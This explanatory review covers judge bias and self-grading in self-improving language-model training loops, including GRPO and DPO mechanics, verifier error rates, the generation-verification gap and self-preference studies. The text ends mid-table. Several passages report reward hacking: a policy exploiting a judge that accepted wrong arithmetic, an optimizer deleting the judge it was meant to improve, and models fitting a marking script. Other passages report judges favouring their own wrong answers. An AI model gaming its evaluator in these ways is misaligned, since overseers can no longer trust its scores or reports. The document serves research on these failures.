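# Judge bias and self-assessment in self-improving AI training loops

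## How a self-improvement loop works and where the judge sits

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly generates outputs, or changes to itself, scores them, and then trains on or keeps the ones that score best. Most current work applies the idea to large language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers have usually improved these models by having people write example answers or pick the better of two answers. That labour is expensive, and it becomes less informative as a model approaches the skill of the people who grade it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for automating the process. It defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and is iterative, so that what one round produces becomes material for the next. Under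 this definition, a separate teacher model or a checking program may supply the scores, provided that the cycle runs by itself once started.

A self-improvement loop needs a way to decide which outputs are better. The model that produces the answers is the policy, and a model that scores them is the judge. The judge may be the policy itself, a copy of it, or a different model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "better" as better according to some evaluator. In nearly all of the work it covers, a machine produces the scores, but a human still audits the outcomes and decides what to deploy. Loops that generate, validate and apply changes with no human review are rare in the published literature, though what the leading companies do internally is known only to the extent that they publish it.

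### One round of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of training into four steps. First, the policy writes several answers to, say, a school maths problem, and the answers differ because the sampling is random. Second, the judge, or whatever stands in its place, scores each answer. Third, the training algorithm turns the raw scores into relative ones. Fourth, it adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes, so that answers with high relative scores become more likely and the others less likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy and more problems.

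Two algorithms recur throughout the research, and they use a score differently.

Direct preference optimization (DPO; *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023) learns from pairs of answers, so a loop must first turn its scores into pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes one recipe: take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt, label them chosen and rejected, and discard the pair if the scores are equal. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did this with four candidates per prompt and the policy as its own judge. For each answer in the pair, DPO computes the log ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under a frozen reference copy. It then adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the chosen answer's ratio and the rejected one's. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human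 Feedback* (2025) explains, the adjustment is larger where the policy currently ranks the pair contrary to the label. If a judge supplied the label, DPO therefore makes its largest corrections where the policy's ranking differs from the judge's, regardless of which is right. If both answers are wrong, DPO still trains the policy towards one of them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) skips the pairs and uses all the scores in a group at once. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to an earlier algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO takes that expectation from the group average instead, and gives each answer an advantage:

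advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled a group of 64 answers for each question. When every answer in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, that GRPO amplifies the wrong answers a checker accepts along with the right ones. An idealised analysis shows that GRPO raises the success rate above that of the starting model, but the analysis holds for any yes-or-no reward, so "success" means acceptance by the checker. However, both algorithms keep the policy near its reference copy, which limits how far bad scores can pull it.

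### Changing the weights or changing the scaffold

A self-improvement loop can change a deployed model's scaffold instead of its weights. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent able to act over many steps. In a scaffold loop, a model proposes a change, the loop runs the changed system on a set of tasks, and an acceptance rule determines whether the new version replaces the old one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a simple case in which Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and the loop keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small evaluation set.

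A bad score affects a scaffold loop differently from weight training, where each score is one small adjustment among thousands and errors in different directions can partly cancel. A scaffold loop makes few decisions, each of which accepts or rejects a whole change, and whatever it keeps becomes the starting point for the next proposal. However, a person can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, whereas nobody can identify what changed by reading a few billion weights.

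*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a scaffold loop that was meant to improve a judge. The judge was a language model that rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and it was scored on how closely its ratings matched those that expert reviewers had already given the same code. A second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the optimizer deleted the judge, and what remained returned unstructured prose with none of the expected ratings.

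### Where the score comes from

A prompted judge is the most flexible source. It is a language model prompted to grade an answer on a scale, accept or reject it, or compare it with another answer. *AudioRSI* (2026), a system that reasons about audio, uses comparison. A copy of the policy compares each candidate with every other in its group, and the candidate's reward is its average result, with a win counting as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A reference-free judge is given the question and an answer, but no correct answer to compare it with. Reference-free judges matter most for self-improvement, because the method is most appealing for tasks where nobody has written down the answers.

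Some loops have no judge and compute the reward from the policy's own behaviour. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent one among the policy's samples and 0 to the rest; *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used 16 samples per question. The same paper tested a confidence reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the answer. This reward rises as the policy concentrates probability on particular tokens. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies both rewards as intrinsic, because they come solely from the model, and contrasts them with external rewards.

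External verifiers include answer keys, test suites that run a program, and proof checkers. Rewards from these sources are called verifiable rewards. Chen and colleagues rank reward sources from most to least reliable as proof checkers, tests and other forms of execution, learned or prompted judges, and the model's own confidence and consistency. In their reading of the literature, loops that use more reliable sources have shown more improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The more reliable sources also cover fewer tasks. Few tasks have a proof checker, but a confidence score exists for any output. Designers can also combine sources. *AudioRSI* adds its self-critique to an outcome reward, so that training still rewards accuracy while the judge distinguishes between lines of reasoning that the outcome reward scores equally.

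Self-play has two meanings in this literature. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) uses it for a model that generates candidate answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts by DPO. Other researchers use it for a model that also writes its own tasks. In R-Zero, one such system described by He and colleagues, a proposer writes problems and a solver trains on them, using its majority vote as the correct answer. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is near 50%, which favours problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. An error in the solver's votes can therefore distort the choice of problems as well as the answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites fifteen works on systems that generate their own tasks, and three that add checks on the generated data.

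### Error rates and the judge–truth gap

Two rates describe the errors of a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a true-positive rate of 89.6% and a false-positive rate of zero. A language model in the same role had a true-positive rate of 83.8% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

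Subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate gives a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. Rad and colleagues derived what J does to training under GRPO. Write p for the probability that the policy answers wrongly, η for the learning rate and σ for the standard deviation of the scores. Then

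dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

When J is above zero, p shrinks towards zero. When J is zero, training doesn't push the policy in either direction, and when J is below zero, wrong answers take over. In this model, any positive J leads to the same result, and a noisy judge only slows progress. The team tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python while artificially corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. By this standard, the language-model checker on MATH-500, with a J of about 0.5, would be good enough.

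Errors of this kind can even be corrected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) injected false positives at a rate of 10% and false negatives at 20%, then adjusted the training for those known rates. The adjusted runs' average score across six mathematics benchmarks was close to that of runs trained on clean rewards.

The reassurance depends on the assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of getting past the judge. Gupta and Joshi call judging errors that fit this assumption random, as opposed to systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, that the policy can learn to produce. A judge's error rates can also change with the model it evaluates. In one measurement they cite, a reference-free verifier went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing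 the answers grew stronger.

What such a loop optimizes is acceptance, and what its developers want is correctness. The judge–truth gap is the difference between the two: the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Zhou shows that it follows directly from the error rates:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

Wrong acceptances widen the gap, while wrong rejections narrow it. Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so it can only be small when the policy is nearly always right. Measuring the gap requires a held-out check, a test of true quality that the loop has no access to, including for training or selection. Zhou used a set of correct final answers and kept it out of the judge's prompts and the training.

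### Four answers, one of them correct

Suppose the policy writes four different answers to a problem. Answer A is correct. The judge accepts A but also the wrong answers B and C, and rejects only D. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those an answer key would have produced.

| Answer | Correct? | Judge's verdict | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
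| A | yes | accept | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| B | no | accept | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| C | no | accept | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| D | no | reject | −1.73 | −0.58 |

In this round, the judge's true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 2/3, so J is 1/3. The correct answer is reinforced a third as strongly as it would be with the answer key, and two wrong answers are each reinforced just as much as the correct one. DPO does no better, because if the loop pairs each accepted answer with the rejected one, two of the three pairs teach the policy to prefer one wrong answer to another.

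J is still positive, and the policy improves at first. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 25% and the judge's verdicts never change. Training eliminates D and leaves A, B and C with a probability of one third each. Accuracy rises from 25% to 33% and acceptance from 75% to 100%, so the gap between them widens from 50 points to 67. The judge now accepts every remaining wrong answer, so J has fallen to zero. Every advantage is also zero, and training stops.

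Unequal starting probabilities make the outcome worse. Rad and colleagues found that GRPO, run long enough, concentrates on whichever correct answer was most probable at the start. GRPO uses only the rewards, so with a judge this consistent, the same result holds for any answers the judge accepts. If B starts slightly more probable than A, the policy in this idealised model eventually gives B every time, with a perfect score and an accuracy of zero. Real runs stop sooner, and the penalty for leaving the reference copy limits how far they go, but they tend toward the same outcome.

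If the judge also rejects A, the advantages become −1 for A, +1 for B, +1 for C and −1 for D. J is then minus two thirds, and training removes the correct answer. Yet the gap in that round is only 25 points, half of what it was with the better judge. The wrong rejection offsets one of the two wrong acceptances, so a small gap in a single round is weak evidence that a judge is sound.

A real loop may enlarge its judge's errors in this way, or errors scattered over thousands of different tasks may cancel out. It is also unclear whether anything measured inside the loop can show which is happening. In the example with equal starting probabilities, the acceptance rate rose from 75% to 100%, as it would have if the policy had been learning the mathematics.

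## When a model can usefully grade its own work

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Solving a sudoku may take a search through many possible grids, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this a computational gap. They also describe a factual gap, like the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader can recognise great prose but can't write it. The case for self-grading rests on such gaps. If a model checks answers better than it writes them, its verdicts contain information that its first attempts don't use, and the model can be trained on that information without a teacher or an answer key.

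### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the idea measurable. Let Q(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f writes. For maths questions this is the share that are correct. A second model, g, scores the answers, and a function w turns each score into a weight. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives a reweighted model f[w(g)]. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement:

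gap(f, g) = Q(f[w(g)]) − Q(f)

In self-grading, the same model writes the answers and judges them. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap on a question is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A model that already scores 99% can gain only one point, so the team also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. A rise from 90% to 95% is a gap of 5 points and a relative gap of 50%.

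Measuring the gap involves no training, so the result doesn't include gains from learning a benchmark's answer format. When the team trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on their own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap. The extra gain came from the models learning to put their answers where the benchmark's marking script could detect them.

### What a mediocre judge can do

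A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to produce a gap. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 280 of the 400 correct ones and 240 of the 600 wrong ones. The judge is wrong about 36% of the answers, but 54% of the 520 it accepts are correct, a gain of 14 points over the model's original 40%.

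The next table keeps the true-positive rate at 70% and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 82% | +42 |
| 40% | 64% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 52% | 44% | +4 |
| 70% | 46% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 37% | −3 |

The benefit vanishes at a false-positive rate of 70%, where the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. A judge that rejected everything would be right 60% of the time and leave nothing to train on, while the judge in the third row is right only 52% of the time and still helps slightly. With a for the model's accuracy, T for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate,

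gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The sign depends only on T − F, which is Youden's index, so filtering helps under the same condition that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested their prediction on real verifiers that accept too much but still separate right from wrong on average. As predicted, training did not amplify the errors. However, close to half of the mistaken reward went to real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks.

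The formula can overstate how much a judge helps when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time, and the judge accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one. Pooled over both questions, T is 90%, F is 10%, and accuracy appears to rise from 50% to 90%. But the judge has only recognised which question was easy, and has not helped the model choose a better answer to either.

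The formula also assumes that the error rates stay fixed. If they did, and if training copied the filtered answers perfectly, repeated rounds would take the model in the example from 40% to 54%, 67%, 78% and eventually 100%. But Song and colleagues found that, across Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on grade-school maths fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models than in small ones. The likely reason is that F climbs towards T as the errors the judge can detect disappear, which also stopped training in the earlier four-answer example.

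### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues used Qwen, Llama and Yi models with only pre-training, sampling 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. The smallest models solved some of the problems, but their gap was at or below zero with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's strength and shrank as the answering model got stronger, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

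The task mattered as much as the size of the model. On 4-by-4 sudoku, Qwen-2 72B had an accuracy of 9% and a gap of 17 points. The 7B model had no gap, even though checking such a grid takes only a few simple comparisons. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap stayed below one point at every size. The team's explanation was that a model has either learned a fact or not, and if it has not, checking adds nothing.

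Davidson and colleagues have since qualified that explanation. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested recall and recognition after each pass through the data. Every model could recognise the facts before it could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed and recognition declined more slowly. The factual gap therefore exists for facts that appeared in training often enough for a model to recognise but too rarely for it to recall. For example, GPT 5.4, an OpenAI flagship at the time of the tests, recalled the scores of 2013 basketball games half the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time.

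By the formula above, a filter with those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. However, the researchers wrote the false scores themselves, whereas in a self-improvement loop the model generates the wrong candidates, so they are already plausible enough for it to produce. The same experiments also exposed a weakness in recognition. After further training on a changed fact, the open models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and old answers as correct.

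How a model is asked to judge its answers can also widen the gap. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare their own answers in pairs, with most of the comparisons between close contenders. With 16 candidate programs per problem, GPT-OSS-20B went from 40.2% to 63.9% on hard coding problems. In a test on real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each bug. Taking the first fix resolved 26.3% of the bugs, scoring the fixes one at a time resolved 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs resolved 33.3%. Scores given one at a time tend to bunch at the top of the scale. On one problem, the judge gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of the 16 programs, though only four were correct.

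### Sharpening and the ceiling on self-improvement

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that a model cannot create information by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how training can help all the same. In their account, self-training performs sharpening: it concentrates probability on the answers that the model already rates most highly. For a question x and a self-assigned reward r, a perfectly sharpened model gives

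answer(x) = the y that maximises r(y | x)

In the simplest version, r is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer. The model doesn't produce its most probable answer by default because it writes one token at a time, and that answer need not start with the most probable token. Finding the most probable answer is a hard search problem, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. This often beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step. Training the model on the selected answers then preserved some of the benefit without the need to draw 50 samples.

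Sharpening has a ceiling, because a fully sharpened model is right on exactly those questions where its top-rated answer is right. On the others, it becomes more consistently wrong. A good answer must also appear in the samples before training can reinforce it. In the model of Rad and colleagues, an answer that starts with zero probability stays there, no matter how good the judge is. Real models give almost every answer some tiny probability, but a loop that draws 16 samples will not find an answer that rare. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems. When the most common answer was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from the samples altogether.

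This ceiling applies to what the model can extract from itself. A loop that runs code or consults another model can exceed it because it brings in new information. Practice on easy problems might also improve performance on harder ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) found some transfer of this kind on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. After training on its own verdicts about puzzles with two or three characters, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model improved from 10.3% to 17.5% on puzzles with six to eight. But its chance of finding at least one correct answer in 32 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that it had become more reliable at reaching solutions it could already find.

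### Training on self-assigned rewards

Qi and colleagues also ran the same training with an answer key, which shows how much of the possible improvement self-grading achieves. The next table gives average accuracy after one round of training, using the best self-grading variant for each model.

| Gemma 3 model | Before | Self-graded | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
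| 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Grading its own work gave the 12B model nearly nine tenths of the benefit of an answer key. In the best variant, the model criticized and revised its answer, then trained on the original and revised versions as a pair. The 1B model improved at one of the four acceptance thresholds tried and got worse at the other three. Picking the right threshold requires some labelled answers, which a closed loop would not have. The gains were also much smaller outside logic puzzles. After training on 20,000 general reasoning prompts, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500.

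*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) instead of preference pairs to train a Qwen 2.5 7B model on Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The judge was a frozen copy of the model that was given only the final expression and no answer key. With the best of four judging prompts, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic. With the other three, the policy found expressions that the judge wrongly accepted, and its reward kept rising while its real performance suffered. The researchers could tell the sound prompt from the exploitable ones because they had the checking program, but on a task without one, all four reward curves might have looked like success.

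The same team then removed human-written problems as well. The model generated 9,000 integration problems, solved them and graded its own solutions, and its score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee rose by 8% to 43%, against 42% for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so the lead over GPT-4o means little. The team also used GPT-4o to judge a different solver, a Qwen model that already scored 50%. Training raised the Qwen model's score to 67%, well above GPT-4o's 42%, as one would expect if checking an integral is easier than finding it.

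Judging smaller pieces of work can help too. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a 72B model compared candidate steps of a solution instead of scoring whole solutions. Over three rounds, its average on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, while with whole-solution scores the average fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The model first learned to judge steps from about 4,000 examples written by OpenAI's o1, so the loop was not fully closed.

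### Grading itself or grading another model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing self-grading with grading by other models. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged other models in its family, and largest when it judged models from other families. Better solvers did not gain more from grading their own answers. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers were more similar to their own.

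Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Part of the difference in gains also arises because a strong model that judges itself checks a strong solver, whereas across families it often checks a weaker one with more room to improve. With its error rates unchanged, the judge in the worked example would add 14 points to a solver that is right 40% of the time and 4 points to one that is right 90% of the time. The rise in accepted errors is therefore better evidence against self-grading than the difference in gains.

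Most of these studies compare self-grading with a single unfiltered answer. A majority vote is a stronger baseline because it also uses several samples, but it needs no judge. On competition maths, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a model scoring twelve of its own candidates achieved almost none of the possible improvement over a majority vote, while three independently trained models achieved all of it. Ma and Zhang found that further reasoning by the same model rarely replaced the majority answer. Results from executed programs did replace it, and they corrected more errors than they introduced at every agreement threshold tested.

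## The biases a model judge brings to its own outputs

Lu and colleagues found that strong solvers accept more of their own wrong answers than weaker solvers do. The cause could be self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, or strong solvers' mistakes could simply be harder to spot. Most studies of self-preference test judges outside training loops. A model compares its own answer with another model's, and the researchers count how often it picks its own. That count alone is weak evidence of bias, because a model that picks its own answer nine times out of ten may have written the better answer that often. The researchers need an independent standard of quality, and estimates of the bias have changed a good deal as they have found better standards.

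### Measuring self-preference against human choices

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used people's choices as the standard. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. Eight models judged pairs that included one of their own replies, and the team measured the difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge picks its own reply | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other reply | people prefer the other)

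GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its reply, but on only 42.5% of those in which they preferred the other reply. The difference gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three of the weaker models had slightly negative scores.

However, people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs. A judge that always chose GPT-4's reply would agree with people 88% of the time, yet have the maximum bias of 1. Part of the 0.52 could therefore reflect a sensible guess about which reply is usually better.

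### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. According to the summary in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), they found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to identify their own outputs, and that models that were better at this showed more self-preference. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style could lead a judge both to recognise a text more easily and to rate it higher.

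*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested how believed authorship affects scores by attaching true and false author labels to texts. A judge's own texts received an average score of 5.16 when the label named the judge as the author and 4.60 when it named another model. Texts by other models averaged 5.09 and 4.52 under the same two labels. The label changed the average score by more than half a point, while the real author changed it by less than a tenth of a point.

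*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, fits less well with the idea that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. Revealing which model had written each answer made self-preference slightly weaker, by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, which suggests that the preference comes more from shared writing habits than from recognising a particular author.

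Wataoka and colleagues had already suggested something similar, namely that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive token:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model. The team sorted pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six models tested favoured the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did, and the preference was about as strong when neither reply was the judge's own. One explanation is that a judge overrates its own text because the text is familiar, and would overrate equally familiar text from any other source. The team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

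Like Panickssery and colleagues, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a link between self-preference and a judge's ability to identify its own outputs, which supports the recognition explanation. This explanation is compatible with the one based on familiarity, since a judge may recognise familiar text more easily.

### When the model's own answer really is better

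Tasks with known answers make it possible to check a judge's choices without human preferences. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and coding, showing each pair in both orders. Two measures use the pairs with exactly one correct answer. The legitimate share is how often the judge was right when it picked its own answer. The harmful rate is how often it picked its own answer when only the other one was correct. The table shows both percentages for MATH-500.

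| Judge | Legitimate share | Harmful rate, average of seven opponents | Harmful rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.5% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.2% | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.7% | 71.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 29.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5% | 39.4% | 20.9% |

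Both percentages can be high at once. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 96% of its self-choices are legitimate, and its harmful rate is 80%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more biased when they are wrong. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. Qwen2.5 72B had a harmful rate of 100% against five of its seven opponents. But those five were mostly weak models that seldom solve a problem the 72B model fails, so these percentages are probably based on very few cases. Against GPT-4o, the rate doesn't rise steadily with size. The average rose more clearly on general knowledge, from 30% for Llama 3.2 3B to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B.

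Having the judge reason before giving its verdict lowered the harmful rate. On the mathematics problems, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. The reductions on general knowledge were smaller.

### Bad judgment or favouritism

Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer, the reason may not be that it wrote the answer. A model that got a question wrong is a poor judge of any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a control that replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Only the extra preference for the judge's own wrong answer counts as bias. When the team applied this control to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, the apparent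 bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.5% to −7.6%.

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the control also reversed which model size looked more biased. Without it, Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own inferior answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the 32B model. With it, the 0.5B model had no bias, since it had been close to guessing. The 32B model guessed less but had a bias of 11.9 points towards its own answers.

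Pombal and colleagues also had judges predict whether a program would pass a particular test, and checked the predictions by running the test. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own failures by its rate on the failures of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Since no false-positive rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. Even a modest false-positive rate on its own code could therefore produce a very large ratio. When judges checked simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1, and only two of the 12 judges had a statistically significant bias.

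Self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored each answer separately. This qualifies Singh and colleagues' case for pairwise comparison, although both answers in their comparisons came from the same model.

The bias did not appear in one related task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) took 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction and offered the model that wrote each draft a correction that a program had verified. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. The comparison models varied widely in strictness, and the sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points. Still, a loop in which a model accepts or rejects a specific correction may be less exposed to this bias than one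 in which it chooses the better of two answers.

### Twenty judges and equally good answers

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers that were equally good. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two further models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. The bias is

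β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ is the share of pairs of other models' answers in which the judge picks a designated answer in both orders.

Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4% (a bias of +0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2% (a bias of −0.229).

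More capable models were not reliably less biased. The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relation to its bias. Of the thirteen models that could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. This is compatible with the rise in bias with size that Roytburg and colleagues found within one model family, since differences between developers' training methods could easily hide such a trend.

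The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. By definition, it counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so ρ₀ is half the share of those pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. This adjusts for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, but not for judges favoring features, such as bullet points, that their own answers happen to have. A positive β can therefore reflect familiarity and style as well as any preference for answers because the judge wrote them.

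Their remedy is to have the judge pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer that wins on most criteria is chosen. This should help because a single stylistic cue can inflate all five scores but is less likely to decide five direct comparisons. In the four strongly self-favouring models that the team tested, the method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Much of that gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking the judges to reason before answering sometimes made the bias slightly worse, unlike in the mathematics tests of Chen and colleagues. Reasoning can expose a wrong calculation, but when there is nothing to calculate, it may only supply arguments for a preference.

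### Style, length and order

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured three biases that don't depend on authorship, using pairs of answers built so that a fair judge should call a tie. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was usually a padded version of the other. Each order pair contained two identical answers. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the markdown, longer or first answer, and −1 means it always preferred the alternative.

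| Judge | Style | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
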